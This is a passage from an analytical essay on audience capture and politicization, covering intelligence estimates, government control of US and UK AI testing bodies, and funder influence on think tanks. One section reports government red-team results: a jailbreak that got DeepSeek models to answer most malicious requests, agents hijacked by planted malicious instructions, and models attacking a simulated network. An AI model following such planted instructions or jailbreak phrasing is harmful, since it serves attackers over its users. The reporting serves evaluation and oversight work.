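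Sometimes adviser and client share a mistaken belief from the start. Before the war of October 1973, Israeli leaders and intelligence officers both assumed that Egypt would attack only alongside Syria and only after it had acquired long-range bombers. Front-line commanders issued warnings from 24 September, but Israel took no steps to mobilise until the day before the war. Rovner calls this "excessive harmony" and treats it as a separate problem. It can arise from wishful thinking or from a small group's desire to agree. Such a shared belief is audience capture only if the analysts hold it because the client does.

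Self-censorship is probably the most common form and certainly the hardest to prove. Analysts can learn a leader's preferences from the newspaper, so nobody has to signal them. When the evidence is evenly balanced, even a slight awareness of those preferences may decide the judgment. In August 1964, analysts at the National Security Agency had to decide from unclear intercepts whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers for a second time. The Johnson administration wanted to say that they had, and the analysts agreed. Later research suggests that the analysts were wrong, but they may have made an honest mistake, since an agency historian called the decision an "analytic coin toss".

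Pillar also describes managers who ask harder questions about drafts that will annoy a policymaker. The effect compounds when several managers review each paper. Suppose analysts write equal numbers of welcome and unwelcome papers, and three managers in turn must approve each one. If each manager approves 90% of the welcome papers they see and 70% of the unwelcome ones, about 73% of the welcome papers will reach the minister but only 34% of the unwelcome ones, a ratio of about two to one. No manager has altered a judgement, and each could defend every rejection as a request for better work.

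### Analysts with policies of their own

Analysts have political opinions too, and can slant their work to promote them. The best American evidence concerns Sihanoukville, a port in Cambodia, which was officially neutral in the Vietnam War. From 1965, CIA economists argued that Prince Sihanouk would not let North Vietnam ship arms through the port. They kept arguing this as contrary signs accumulated, and conceded only in mid-1970, when the officers who had overthrown Sihanouk produced proof of the shipments.

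President Nixon suspected that the analysts had deliberately played down the port. A CIA history, which Warner summarises, found some truth in this. Several participants told its author they had believed the military wanted to expand the war into Cambodia, and had been determined not to give it an excuse. The author concluded that their policy preferences had reinforced an existing intellectual bias.

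Pillar expects analysts to push their own policies only rarely, because objectivity is central to how intelligence officers see themselves. Warner is less sure, since pressure from above happens even though it is also risky and self-defeating. Neither has a count of such cases. An analyst who pushes a private policy has not been captured by the client, who may want the opposite, but the resulting estimate is no more reliable than one bent to please the client.

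The mere fear of such sabotage does damage. Leaders who suspect their analysts look for people who will tell them what they want to hear. The analysts see this as manipulation and become more guarded, which the leaders take as proof of disloyalty. Rovner finds this cycle in Nixon's dealings with the CIA.

### When leaders apply pressure

Leaders can ignore estimates they dislike, but Rovner argues that some risk a scandal by trying to change them because they need the agencies' support to win arguments at home. Intelligence carries authority because it draws on secrets that critics can't inspect. An agency's endorsement may persuade doubters when a minister's word does not, and its open dissent would strengthen their case.

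Leaders push intelligence agencies only when they have publicly committed themselves to a contested policy and also face at least one "critical constituency", a domestic group able to damage the policy or the leader's career. Rovner expects direct pressure when both conditions are strong and hints when either is weaker. He tests this against three rival explanations: friendship between intelligence chiefs and leaders, agencies' organisational closeness to policymaking, and agencies' dependence on leaders for money and protection.

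His evidence is six cases in three pairs, including the 1976 Team B exercise, in which President Ford let outside hardliners challenge the official estimate of Soviet forces. Five ended in politicization, leaving only one in which leaders held back, although changes over time within the five provide some further contrast.

The theory explains when leaders pressure analysts, but not when analysts shift their estimates toward policy without being pressured. Rovner defines politicization as an attempt to manipulate intelligence, while for Pillar it is enough that analysts know what their boss wants. Pillar's definition is closer to audience capture, but Rovner's is much easier to check against the record.

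### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

The one case of restraint comes from spring 1964, when the Office of National Estimates disputed the domino theory, the belief that if South Vietnam fell to communism its neighbours would follow. President Johnson's White House ignored the criticism and did not try to change it. Johnson had avoided any firm public commitment on Vietnam, and few voters were paying attention. In one week that spring, only 100 of the 38,970 letters and messages the White House received were about the war.

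By 1967 Johnson had committed himself to a war of attrition. Officials promised a "crossover point", after which the enemy would lose fighters faster than it could replace them. Congress was restless and the antiwar movement was large, so the number of enemy fighters had become a public measure of success. Then Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, concluded from captured documents that the enemy might have twice as many fighters as the military said.

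Much of the dispute was about whom to count. The military command wanted to leave out part-time militia and political organisers, many of them unarmed women, children and old men. Adams estimated that these irregulars laid the booby traps that caused a fifth of American casualties, and the CIA saw them as a source of replacements. In August the two sides agreed to list the groups separately.

| August 1967 | Military command | CIA |
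|---|---|---|
| Regular troops, support troops and guerrillas | 221,000 | 281,000 |
| Part-time militia and political organisers | 210,000 | 210,000 |
| Total | 431,000 | 491,000 |

Washington would not accept two totals. At a conference in Saigon in September, the military refused any count that included the militia. George Carver, who led the CIA's delegation, cabled his director, Richard Helms, that the officers were plainly under orders to keep the total below 300,000. Helms sent a reply that was still classified when Rovner wrote, and Carver gave in. The November estimate put the enemy at 223,000 to 248,000. It gave no figure for the militia and had no footnote recording the CIA's dissent, though such footnotes were standard practice.

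Both sides had accepted the figure of 210,000 in August. Subtracting it from the military's own total leaves 221,000, almost exactly the bottom of the published range, so most of the reduction came from leaving people out rather than from new information. Yet the estimate still counted militia among the enemy's casualties, so losses of about 170,000 looked ruinous for a force of that size.

The motive is on record. General Creighton Abrams cabled that including the militia would raise the total far above the 299,000 given to the press, after months of "projecting an image of success". Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme in Vietnam, complained that the CIA's method would produce "a politically unacceptable total". When one CIA officer questioned the official numbers, Johnson's national security adviser said, "I'm sorry you won't support your president."

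James Wirtz, a scholar of the episode, denies that it was politicization. He argues that the CIA's methods were poor, that counting enemy troops was traditionally the military's job, and that the White House let the CIA make its case for months. Rovner answers that a White House interested only in accuracy would have accepted the August compromise. Wirtz's points concern whose count was better, and the CIA may well have been wrong about that. But they don't explain the ceiling on the count, which officials defended by citing its effect on press coverage.

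This is strong evidence of politicization but a poor example of audience capture, because there is little sign that Carver or Helms changed their minds when they changed their advice. Carver put his name to a number he had opposed for months, and Helms later said that it "didn't mean a damn" which figures they agreed on. Well-documented cases tend to be of this kind, because people who know they are being pressured write angry cables.

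The comparison with 1964 supports the theory but doesn't rule out another explanation. Johnson's relations with his CIA director were cold in 1964, while Helms had a regular seat at high-level discussions in 1967, so friendship could also explain why there was more pressure in 1967. Rovner argues that domestic politics better explains the timing.

In a similar dispute in 2015, analysts complained that US Central Command was rewriting their conclusions about the war on the Islamic State group (ISIS). Rovner, in *Is Someone Politicizing Intelligence on ISIS?*, saw no sign that the White House was involved. This fitted his theory, since President Obama's commitment was vague and the opposition unfocused. The dispute may have arisen innocently, because the two sides were using different measures. For example, a command could report success by counting dead fighters while analysts reported failure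 because little territory had been recaptured.

### Iraq and what counts as evidence

In 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was working toward nuclear ones. After the invasion, inspectors found no such weapons. In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee blamed analysts' bias and poor management, which had let several reports from one source pass as independent confirmation. In 2005, the Silberman–Robb commission told the president that the agencies had been "dead wrong" and blamed weak collection and analysis. It cleared policymakers of pressing the agencies toward a predetermined view.

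The timing of the errors gives the inquiries' findings some support. United Nations inspectors left Iraq in 1998, after which analysts had few sources and reasoned largely from Saddam Hussein's past behaviour. In December 2000, before George W. Bush took office, a national estimate concluded that Iraq had expanded its biological weapons programme. It relied on a single source, codenamed Curveball, whose story turned out to be fabricated. In April 2001, CIA analysts decided that aluminium tubes bound for Iraq were probably meant for enriching uranium, while engineers at the Department of Energy pointed out that the dimensions matched an artillery rocket. The new administration was paying little attention to intelligence at the time, so pressure from it can't explain these errors.

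Rovner focuses on how the estimates changed after the summer of 2002, when the administration was committed to confronting Iraq and senators began to ask for firmer evidence. The estimates became more ominous, although little new information had arrived, and the published versions lost their caveats. One anonymous analyst, who had written about how little the agencies knew, remembered a supervisor replying, "This is not what the administration is looking for." When inspectors returned and found nothing, the agencies did not revise their conclusions. *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, an SMU interview about the book that grew out of this research, describes the American and British inquiries as fundamentally wrong about what happened before the war.

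Pillar, who was the senior US intelligence officer for the Middle East at the time, thinks that looking for direct pressure on analysts misses most of what matters. Analysts had already spent their energy resisting claims about al-Qaeda and were less willing to fight again over weapons. They failed to argue for less likely explanations of Saddam Hussein's behaviour, one of which was correct. Pillar adds that very few cases of policy influencing estimates can be proved, because nobody can know what an agency would have said under a different policy.

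The two sides therefore want different evidence. The commission looked for policymakers who had pressured analysts. If Pillar is right, an agency under no pressure and one that has learned to conform without it would leave much the same records, so a record with no sign of pressure proves little. But that also makes his claim very hard to refute, and Pillar, as a senior officer in agencies that were blamed, has reason to spread the blame. Rovner's test falls between the two. He looks first for documents that show pressure. If there are none, he requires all three of the following: complaints from several people, a break with normal procedure, and an estimate that hides doubt.

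Rovner concedes that a harsher tone without new evidence could have causes other than political pressure, and he had far fewer documents for Iraq than for Vietnam. Probably the agencies came to believe in the weapons largely on their own, and political pressure helped turn a shaky belief into a confident public one.

Rovner finds much the same pattern in Britain and the United States, even though British officials from policy departments sit on the Joint Intelligence Committee while American analysts draft national estimates without policymakers in the room. If closeness to policymakers were the main cause, Britain should have had the worse problem. The American arrangement seems to have given little protection once leaders badly needed support.

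### The Venezuela assessment

In the most recent American case, the analysts refused to change their answer. The National Intelligence Council is a group of senior analysts who write joint assessments for all the US intelligence agencies. In January 2025 the White House asked it whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. Curlee, by then on the National Security Council staff, passed on the request. She writes that its wording closely matched the conditions for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which the administration then invoked to deport Venezuelan immigrants.

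The council concluded that the gang was not acting on the orders of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. Curlee reports that the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, to "rethink" the finding, and that Collins stood by it. In May 2025 Gabbard dismissed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, according to Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims* (2025). It also said that the two had opposed President Trump, but gave no examples, WOKV reported. Gabbard moved the council from the CIA to her own headquarters, according to The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials*.

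Each side thus accused the other of politicization, an accusation that is itself useful against an opponent. Betts (2025), in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, judges that the administration's abuses far outweigh any lapses by analysts, but expects whichever party is out of power to distrust the agencies from now on. The administration's wider complaint has some substance. Curlee, a severe critic, accepts that an official review found real flaws in a 2016–17 assessment of Russian election interference, including a rushed timetable. Those flaws do not show that the Venezuela assessment was biased, and officials have offered no evidence that it was.

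The case fits Rovner's conditions, since the administration had publicly committed itself and the courts could block the deportations. In his earlier cases the agencies eventually gave way, but here the analysts kept the estimate they thought the evidence supported, so there was no capture in this instance. The dismissals may matter more for later estimates, because the analysts writing them know what happened to Collins. Curlee argues that the whole workforce has learned to keep quiet. That is plausible, but nobody can measure how many warnings analysts have withheld.

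*US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reports that the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the council in 2025 and has only partly resumed. Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and her acting successor removed roughly 50 staff within days, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In July the White House published selected raw reports to support a claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election, despite the agencies' joint conclusion that Beijing had not tried to affect the result. All of this happened even though formal analytic standards and an intelligence ombudsman were in place.

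### What carries over to advice on AI

Most ways to bend an estimate require only a hierarchy and superiors whose preferences are known. An AI testing institute has managers who review drafts and a minister whose speeches are public, so uneven review, repeated questions and tactful wording could bend its findings much as they do estimates at the CIA.

The larger difference between intelligence agencies and official AI testers is secrecy. Leaders want an intelligence agency's endorsement because outsiders can't check it. But outsiders can rerun many tests of AI models, so an official tester's endorsement is less useful to a leader who needs to silence critics. This difference disappears when a government classifies a finding, such as one on biological weapons, or when a company lets only one tester see an unreleased model.

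Intelligence agencies also work mainly for one client, and can't go to the newspapers when that client misquotes them. A think tank or an international panel can publish a correction, brief the legislature or look for another funder, though readers, legislators and funders have preferences of their own.

Official testing bodies most resemble intelligence agencies, because they too depend on a single government and keep some of their findings secret. If Rovner's theory holds for them, the pressure will be greatest when a government has staked its reputation on a claim about AI, whether alarming or reassuring, and legislators, courts or voters have begun to doubt it. This may not be when AI is most dangerous.

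## Government control of official AI testing bodies

A government that runs its own AI testing body can shape what the public learns about AI without altering any test results. It chooses the body's name, mandate, budget and director, which models the staff test, which office the body reports to and whether it may publish. These choices can shape what the public learns even when each is reasonable and the staff are honest. The American centre now called CAISI is the clearest case, because the government has changed most of these arrangements since June 2025.

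### Names and mandates

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since then, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Its reports from before this last change carry the name CAISI.

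A testing body can be renamed without its work changing, but its mandate affects which findings are likely. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current mandate, which is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Staff therefore have little reason to look for dangers that are still too speculative to demonstrate, so findings about them can be missing without anyone suppressing them. The restriction also has a merit, because outsiders can often check a claim about a demonstrable risk within weeks. Staff don't seem to interpret the mandate very narrowly, since NIST's list of the centre's work includes guidance on preparing for incidents while a model is still in training.

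Other parts of the mandate give CAISI a stake in the success of American companies. Its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping secure US dominance of international standards. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: spreading AI through the US economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. A public finding that a leading American model is dangerous would make some of this work harder. The centre therefore has a conflict of interest, though this is not evidence that any result has been affected.

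In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI), four months before the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute. The government said AISI would concentrate on serious threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, the new name mostly described what the staff were already doing. Still, an institute that doesn't study bias won't report any, however honest its staff are. AISI has continued to publish test results for named models since the change.

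### Money

According to ABC News, CAISI's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which would put AISI's at roughly $80 million. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants Congress to spend more on CAISI, gives its operating budget as $15 million, though the two figures may count different things. IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year for the AI readiness work that Trump assigned it in his AI Action Plan of July 2025. Both budget figures are less than a fifth of that.

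A tester this short of money has to skip most of its assignments or do them superficially. Its staff will probably start with the tests that the government specifically requested, and may never get to dangers that no official has mentioned. This can happen even if nobody cut the budget for that purpose. A small budget also makes the centre depend on partners. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the centre.

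More money would let the staff test more, but it would not make them independent, because the same government would be paying. AISI has eight times the budget and is in the same position. ABC News reports that OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. The request alone isn't enough to show whether this is good sense or a preference for a tester OpenAI already knows.

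### Directors and the White House

In April 2026 the administration dismissed the centre's director, Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, after four days in the post. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August that many people blamed the dismissal on the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Earlier in the year the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". This makes the explanation plausible but does not establish why Burns lost the job. His past work at Anthropic was also a reasonable objection to his appointment, because the centre tests the company's models, although recusing himself from those tests might have resolved it.

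Burns had no time to produce a finding, so the dismissal can hardly have been punishment for one. Its effect on successors may matter more, as with the dismissals over the Venezuela assessment. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Reuters that Fall had resigned, according to the Taiwanese outlet TechNews (2026). Khanna's letter describes the departure as a resignation in one place and, citing press reports, as an abrupt removal by the White House in another. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

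In October The Information, a technology news site, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the story, which relies on unnamed officials. One of them, from the Commerce Department, said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier. That would have been around the time of Burns's dismissal, but nothing published connects the two events.

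In November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report relied on two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. The October and November accounts are broadly consistent, but neither shows that anyone at the White House has changed a test result.

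A new reporting line can still change the advice, since whoever is in charge can set priorities and review some drafts more strictly than others, as at the intelligence agencies. If the reporting is informal, outsiders may not know who made the request. But the centre was not free of politics before, since the commerce secretary is also a political appointee. The secretary, Howard Lutnick, supplied the triumphant quotation in the centre's first report on Chinese models.

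There is a serious case for the move. A White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor, and some people told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Events in the summer of 2026 support this case. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre was only peripherally involved in these decisions, which came out of a struggle among officials and business leaders with access to Trump. Fall was reportedly briefed on what the Anthropic model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. Testers' independence is of little use if nobody consults them. This is the old dispute between Kent and Gates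 about how close analysts should be to policymakers, and the American centre seems to have had the drawbacks of both positions: little influence and not much protection.

### What the centre asked about Chinese models

Every evaluation of a particular model that NIST lists since the 2025 renaming is of a Chinese model, with American models as the standard of comparison. The earlier institute had also tested unreleased models jointly with its British counterpart. The new focus on Chinese models was official policy. In the Action Plan, Trump told the centre to study them and, as appropriate, publish evaluations of their censorship and of how closely they follow Communist Party talking points.

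NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the first large report, came out in September 2025. Staff compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, and the best American model outperformed DeepSeek's on almost all of them. When staff used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Staff also built agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, and planted malicious instructions in their way. The DeepSeek agents were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow them. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

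Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The results support a narrower conclusion. The jailbreak result matters to a business that builds a service on DeepSeek's model, but it is less relevant to what a criminal could do with the model. This is because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and the centre's staff have since acknowledged that anyone who runs such a model can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. The propaganda test was also designed to detect only the Chinese government's line, so it could not reveal an American slant even if the staff ran it honestly.

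The results of later evaluations were less flattering to American companies:

| Chinese model | Date | Ability compared with American models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best on almost every benchmark |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Behind the leaders, but the best Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Similar to GPT-5, about eight months behind the leaders |
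| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Well behind the leaders on cyber tests, the only ones run |

In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI already saw signs of growing depth among Chinese developers. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro was more awkward for Lutnick's message. In 2025, CAISI staff had said that DeepSeek lagged on cost because one American model did similar work for 35% less on average. CAISI (2026) then found V4 cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It published its rule for choosing that equivalent, so readers could see that it had not picked a convenient rival.

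The same evaluation shows how much the measured gap between two models depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek said V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then two months old, while the centre's staff judged it level with the eight-month-old GPT-5. On the centre's five science and mathematics tests, V4 averaged 90.6% and Opus 4.6 averaged 88.8%. On the other four tests, which covered cyberattacks, software engineering and abstract reasoning, V4 averaged 49% and Opus 4.6 averaged 62%.

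The second group of tests deserves more trust here. Most scores in the first group are above 90%, which leaves little room for a better model to stand out. Two of the tests in the second group used questions that are not public, so a developer could not easily have trained its model on the answers, although outsiders also can't rerun those tests. The staff chose their benchmarks before seeing any results, so they could not drop tests that turned out badly, but they could still have chosen tests on which they expected Chinese models to struggle.

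The centre's later findings have some outside support. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber abilities close to those of Opus 4.6. AISI chose GLM-5.2 for its own cyber tests as a candidate for the leading open-weight model in that field at its release. This corroborates the findings only weakly, because it concerns GLM-5.2's rank among open-weight models rather than the gap between it and American models, and because CAISI and AISI work together. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) staff also reported near-frontier performance in Chinese models and complained that America had no open-weight alternative that could match them on price and performance, which does not fit well with the claim that "American AI dominates".

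In 2026, critics mainly complained about what the centre left out. Khanna objected that it had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship, and its published evaluation of V4 covers capability and cost but includes no such test. The House committee warned in its report that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The centre is unlikely to have omitted these results to please the administration, which had asked for them and would presumably have welcomed them. A staff shortage or diplomacy with Beijing may explain the omission, but nobody has documented either.

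The published record does not show audience capture in the evaluations. The government clearly preferred to hear that American models were far ahead, but the staff reported that the lead was shrinking, that a Chinese model was cheaper, and that GLM-5.2 resisted attacks somewhat better than other Chinese open-weight models. Government influence is much easier to see in the choice of which country's models to report on.

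### Permission to publish

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government carried out an executive order that Trump had signed a week earlier. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) says the Journal cited several unnamed people familiar with the matter. Gizmodo's summary identifies Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the story, replying that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

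Reports on Chinese models kept appearing despite the halt. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed six days later, and NIST has since added an item on GLM-5.3, a model from August. The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" is therefore too simple. If the halt applied mainly to American models, the government would be publishing weaknesses in foreign products while withholding those in domestic ones, which could give readers a wrong overall impression even if every published finding were accurate.

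The Kimi K3 assessment gives a small example of this imbalance. The testers had models attack a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven out of ten for the best models. The assessment names Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 but not the American models, which were more dangerous on this test. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the figures don't show what an ordinary customer could do with them.

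Secrecy can be justified because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks may help an attacker. The Journal's sources linked the halt to fears that models such as Mythos could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In the June order, Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for testing AI models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, supported these security aims in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, but asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. The government might serve both purposes by publishing summaries that leave out the attack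 methods, as it did for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

Members of Congress asked more questions in August. Five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it was limiting access to advanced models (Washington Examiner, *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*, 2026). In his letter ten days later, Khanna asked why the White House had removed the centre's directors, why the centre had taken down documents about its testing agreements with companies, and what justified blocking its reports. Khanna relied on press reports for these claims, so the letter does not independently confirm them. In October, Democrats were still pressing the White House about its testing framework, which remained secret (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

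The framework is the voluntary arrangement, also created by the June order, under which companies give the government early access to their most advanced models. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act to learn how it works. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported the suit in early September, along with allegations that the administration might be using the framework to hide corruption. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came in a letter from Cairncross's office.

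No one has shown that an official altered a finding at CAISI, and withholding documents doesn't prove corruption. Critics quoted by the Associated Press said only that they feared officials could alter findings. But the lack of a known case is less reassuring for the classified tests than for the published ones. Outsiders could compare CAISI's DeepSeek V4 results with DeepSeek's own and see why they differed. They can't do that for an American model if the government withholds its scores, the test used and the standard it had to meet.

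## How funders shape what think tanks study and say

A think tank has more freedom than CAISI or AISI, because it usually has several funders and can turn one down. Funders still have a good deal of influence over what think tanks tell governments. They choose which questions to pay for and which organisations to support, often picking ones that already agree with them. Staff can become wary of saying anything that might lose them the next grant, and occasionally a funder asks for a change to a report. The choice of organisations and questions can skew the advice a minister receives without anyone being dishonest.

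### Choosing whom and what to fund

In 1994 the charitable foundation of the oil company Mobil drew up a list of grants and noted what the company would gain from most of them. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) quotes from the list, which later leaked. One entry concerns a research station in Bermuda, where a Dr Knap had findings that were "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities". Nothing in the entry suggests that Knap had adjusted his findings for Mobil. The foundation liked them and wanted more of the same work.

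*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of "industrial selection". In research on irregular heartbeats, drug companies backed scientists whose methods tended to show that a class of drugs was safe and effective. The funding helped those scientists become leaders in the field, which made their methods more influential.

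Suppose ten think tanks honestly estimate the chance that some AI system will cause a disaster, and their answers run from 5% to 50% in steps of five percentage points. If each publishes one report a year, a minister who averages the reports gets 27.5%. Now a funder who prefers low figures pays the three groups with the lowest estimates to publish five reports each. The average falls to about 18%, although no group has changed its estimate. A funder who prefers high figures could raise it to about 37% by paying the three groups with the highest estimates instead.

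Funders can get a similar result by funding research on some questions and not others. Coca-Cola has funded extensive research on the link between inactivity and obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues stress that such research can be sound, and even important, while drawing attention away from the sponsor's product.

Sometimes a funder chooses what a think tank studies by commissioning a report. According to the Quincy Institute, the United Arab Emirates paid the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, $250,000 in 2016 for a private study of whether the country should join an agreement on missile technology. The agreement had hindered its attempts to import drones. The Emirati ambassador praised the study and thought it would "help push the debate in the right direction", but there is no evidence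 that the think tank would have reached a different conclusion for another client.

This is how philanthropy normally works, and it isn't in itself audience capture, because no adviser has changed their judgement. A foundation that believes a danger is neglected has good reason to pay people who want to study it. So when a funder and a think tank agree, the agreement alone doesn't show whether the funding influenced the think tank's opinion or the funder chose a think tank that already held it.

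### When grantees hold back

Some funders openly stop giving money to groups that disagree with them. The coal company Peabody had often given money to the St. Louis branch of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, but stopped after the branch criticised fossil fuels to the Environmental Protection Agency. When the branch's president asked about the missing grant, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends", as Bertrand and colleagues recount.

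The best direct testimony on how funders shape think tanks' work comes from research on nuclear weapons policy. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) looked up the donors of 45 leading foreign policy and defence think tanks. They counted donors as having a vested interest if they were companies that help make or maintain nuclear weapons or governments that base their security on them. Effectively all the think tanks had such a donor, with 58% listing companies and 91% listing governments.

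The survey's finding is weaker than it sounds because the test is easy to meet. The list of governments includes every NATO member, so a small Norwegian grant for work on an unrelated subject would be enough. Nearly every think tank had the tie, which leaves no untied group for comparison, so the survey can't show what effect the money has.

Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who had managed grants for funders. All but one or two of the analysts admitted censoring themselves. When asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it, one answered "all the time". The grant managers described the same pressure. One, at an arms contractor, said the company cared little about the research itself but hoped recipients would think twice before contradicting its interests. Another, formerly at a foreign ministry,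 said the ministry's main deterrent was its power to refuse future grants.

Direct interference was rarer. One researcher resigned after a director cancelled a project, reportedly under pressure from its main funder. Another interviewee had worked at a think tank that closed when its largest donor, a government, suddenly withdrew its money. The interviewee was certain the reasons were political.

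Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed thirteen anonymous people, some of them suggested by other interviewees, and did not choose them to be representative, so the interviews cannot show how common self-censorship is. Still, analysts have little reason to invent stories about their own timidity, and the grant managers' accounts fit theirs. On this evidence, funding changed what some analysts wrote. It is less clear that it changed what they thought, since people who knowingly leave out a view still hold it.

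The analysts disagreed about whether having many donors helps. One thought that a mix of funders protected intellectual freedom. Another said that conflicting donors forced analysts to water down their arguments until nobody could object. A third, whose think tank had close ties to one main funder, felt fairly secure because the funder could not easily withdraw the money. If that experience is typical, the length and security of a grant may matter as much as the number of donors.

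Emails offer some evidence of how think tanks handle texts that concern their funders. In one case described by the Quincy Institute, the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, let the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates, one of its funders, comment on a draft about US policy toward Iran. The author accepted some of his smaller changes and kept her main argument. In another case, the Center for American Progress drafted a statement on the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi that called for consequences for Saudi Arabia. After an internal email exchange, it asked only for "additional steps to reassess" the relationship. The centre had previously received more than $500,000 a year from the Emirates, a Saudi ally. The link between the money and the changed conclusion is an inference, because staff can soften a statement for many reasons.

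### Before and after a grant

To measure the effect of money more generally, researchers need records of what many organisations said before and after receiving it. US federal agencies must publish most proposed rules and invite comments, which are publicly available. Bertrand and colleagues matched the comments that organisations posted between 2003 and 2016 to grants from the charitable foundations of large American companies.

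A drug company and a health charity might comment on the same rules every year whether or not money passes between them. The researchers therefore compared the same company and non-profit across different years. In an average year, a pair had a 0.175% chance of commenting on the same rule. A grant in that year or the year before was associated with a 76% increase in that chance, to about 0.31%. The increase was 46% after adjusting for how active each organisation was each year. In this stricter analysis, grants made the year after a comment showed no such link, so grants do not appear to be rewards for earlier comments.

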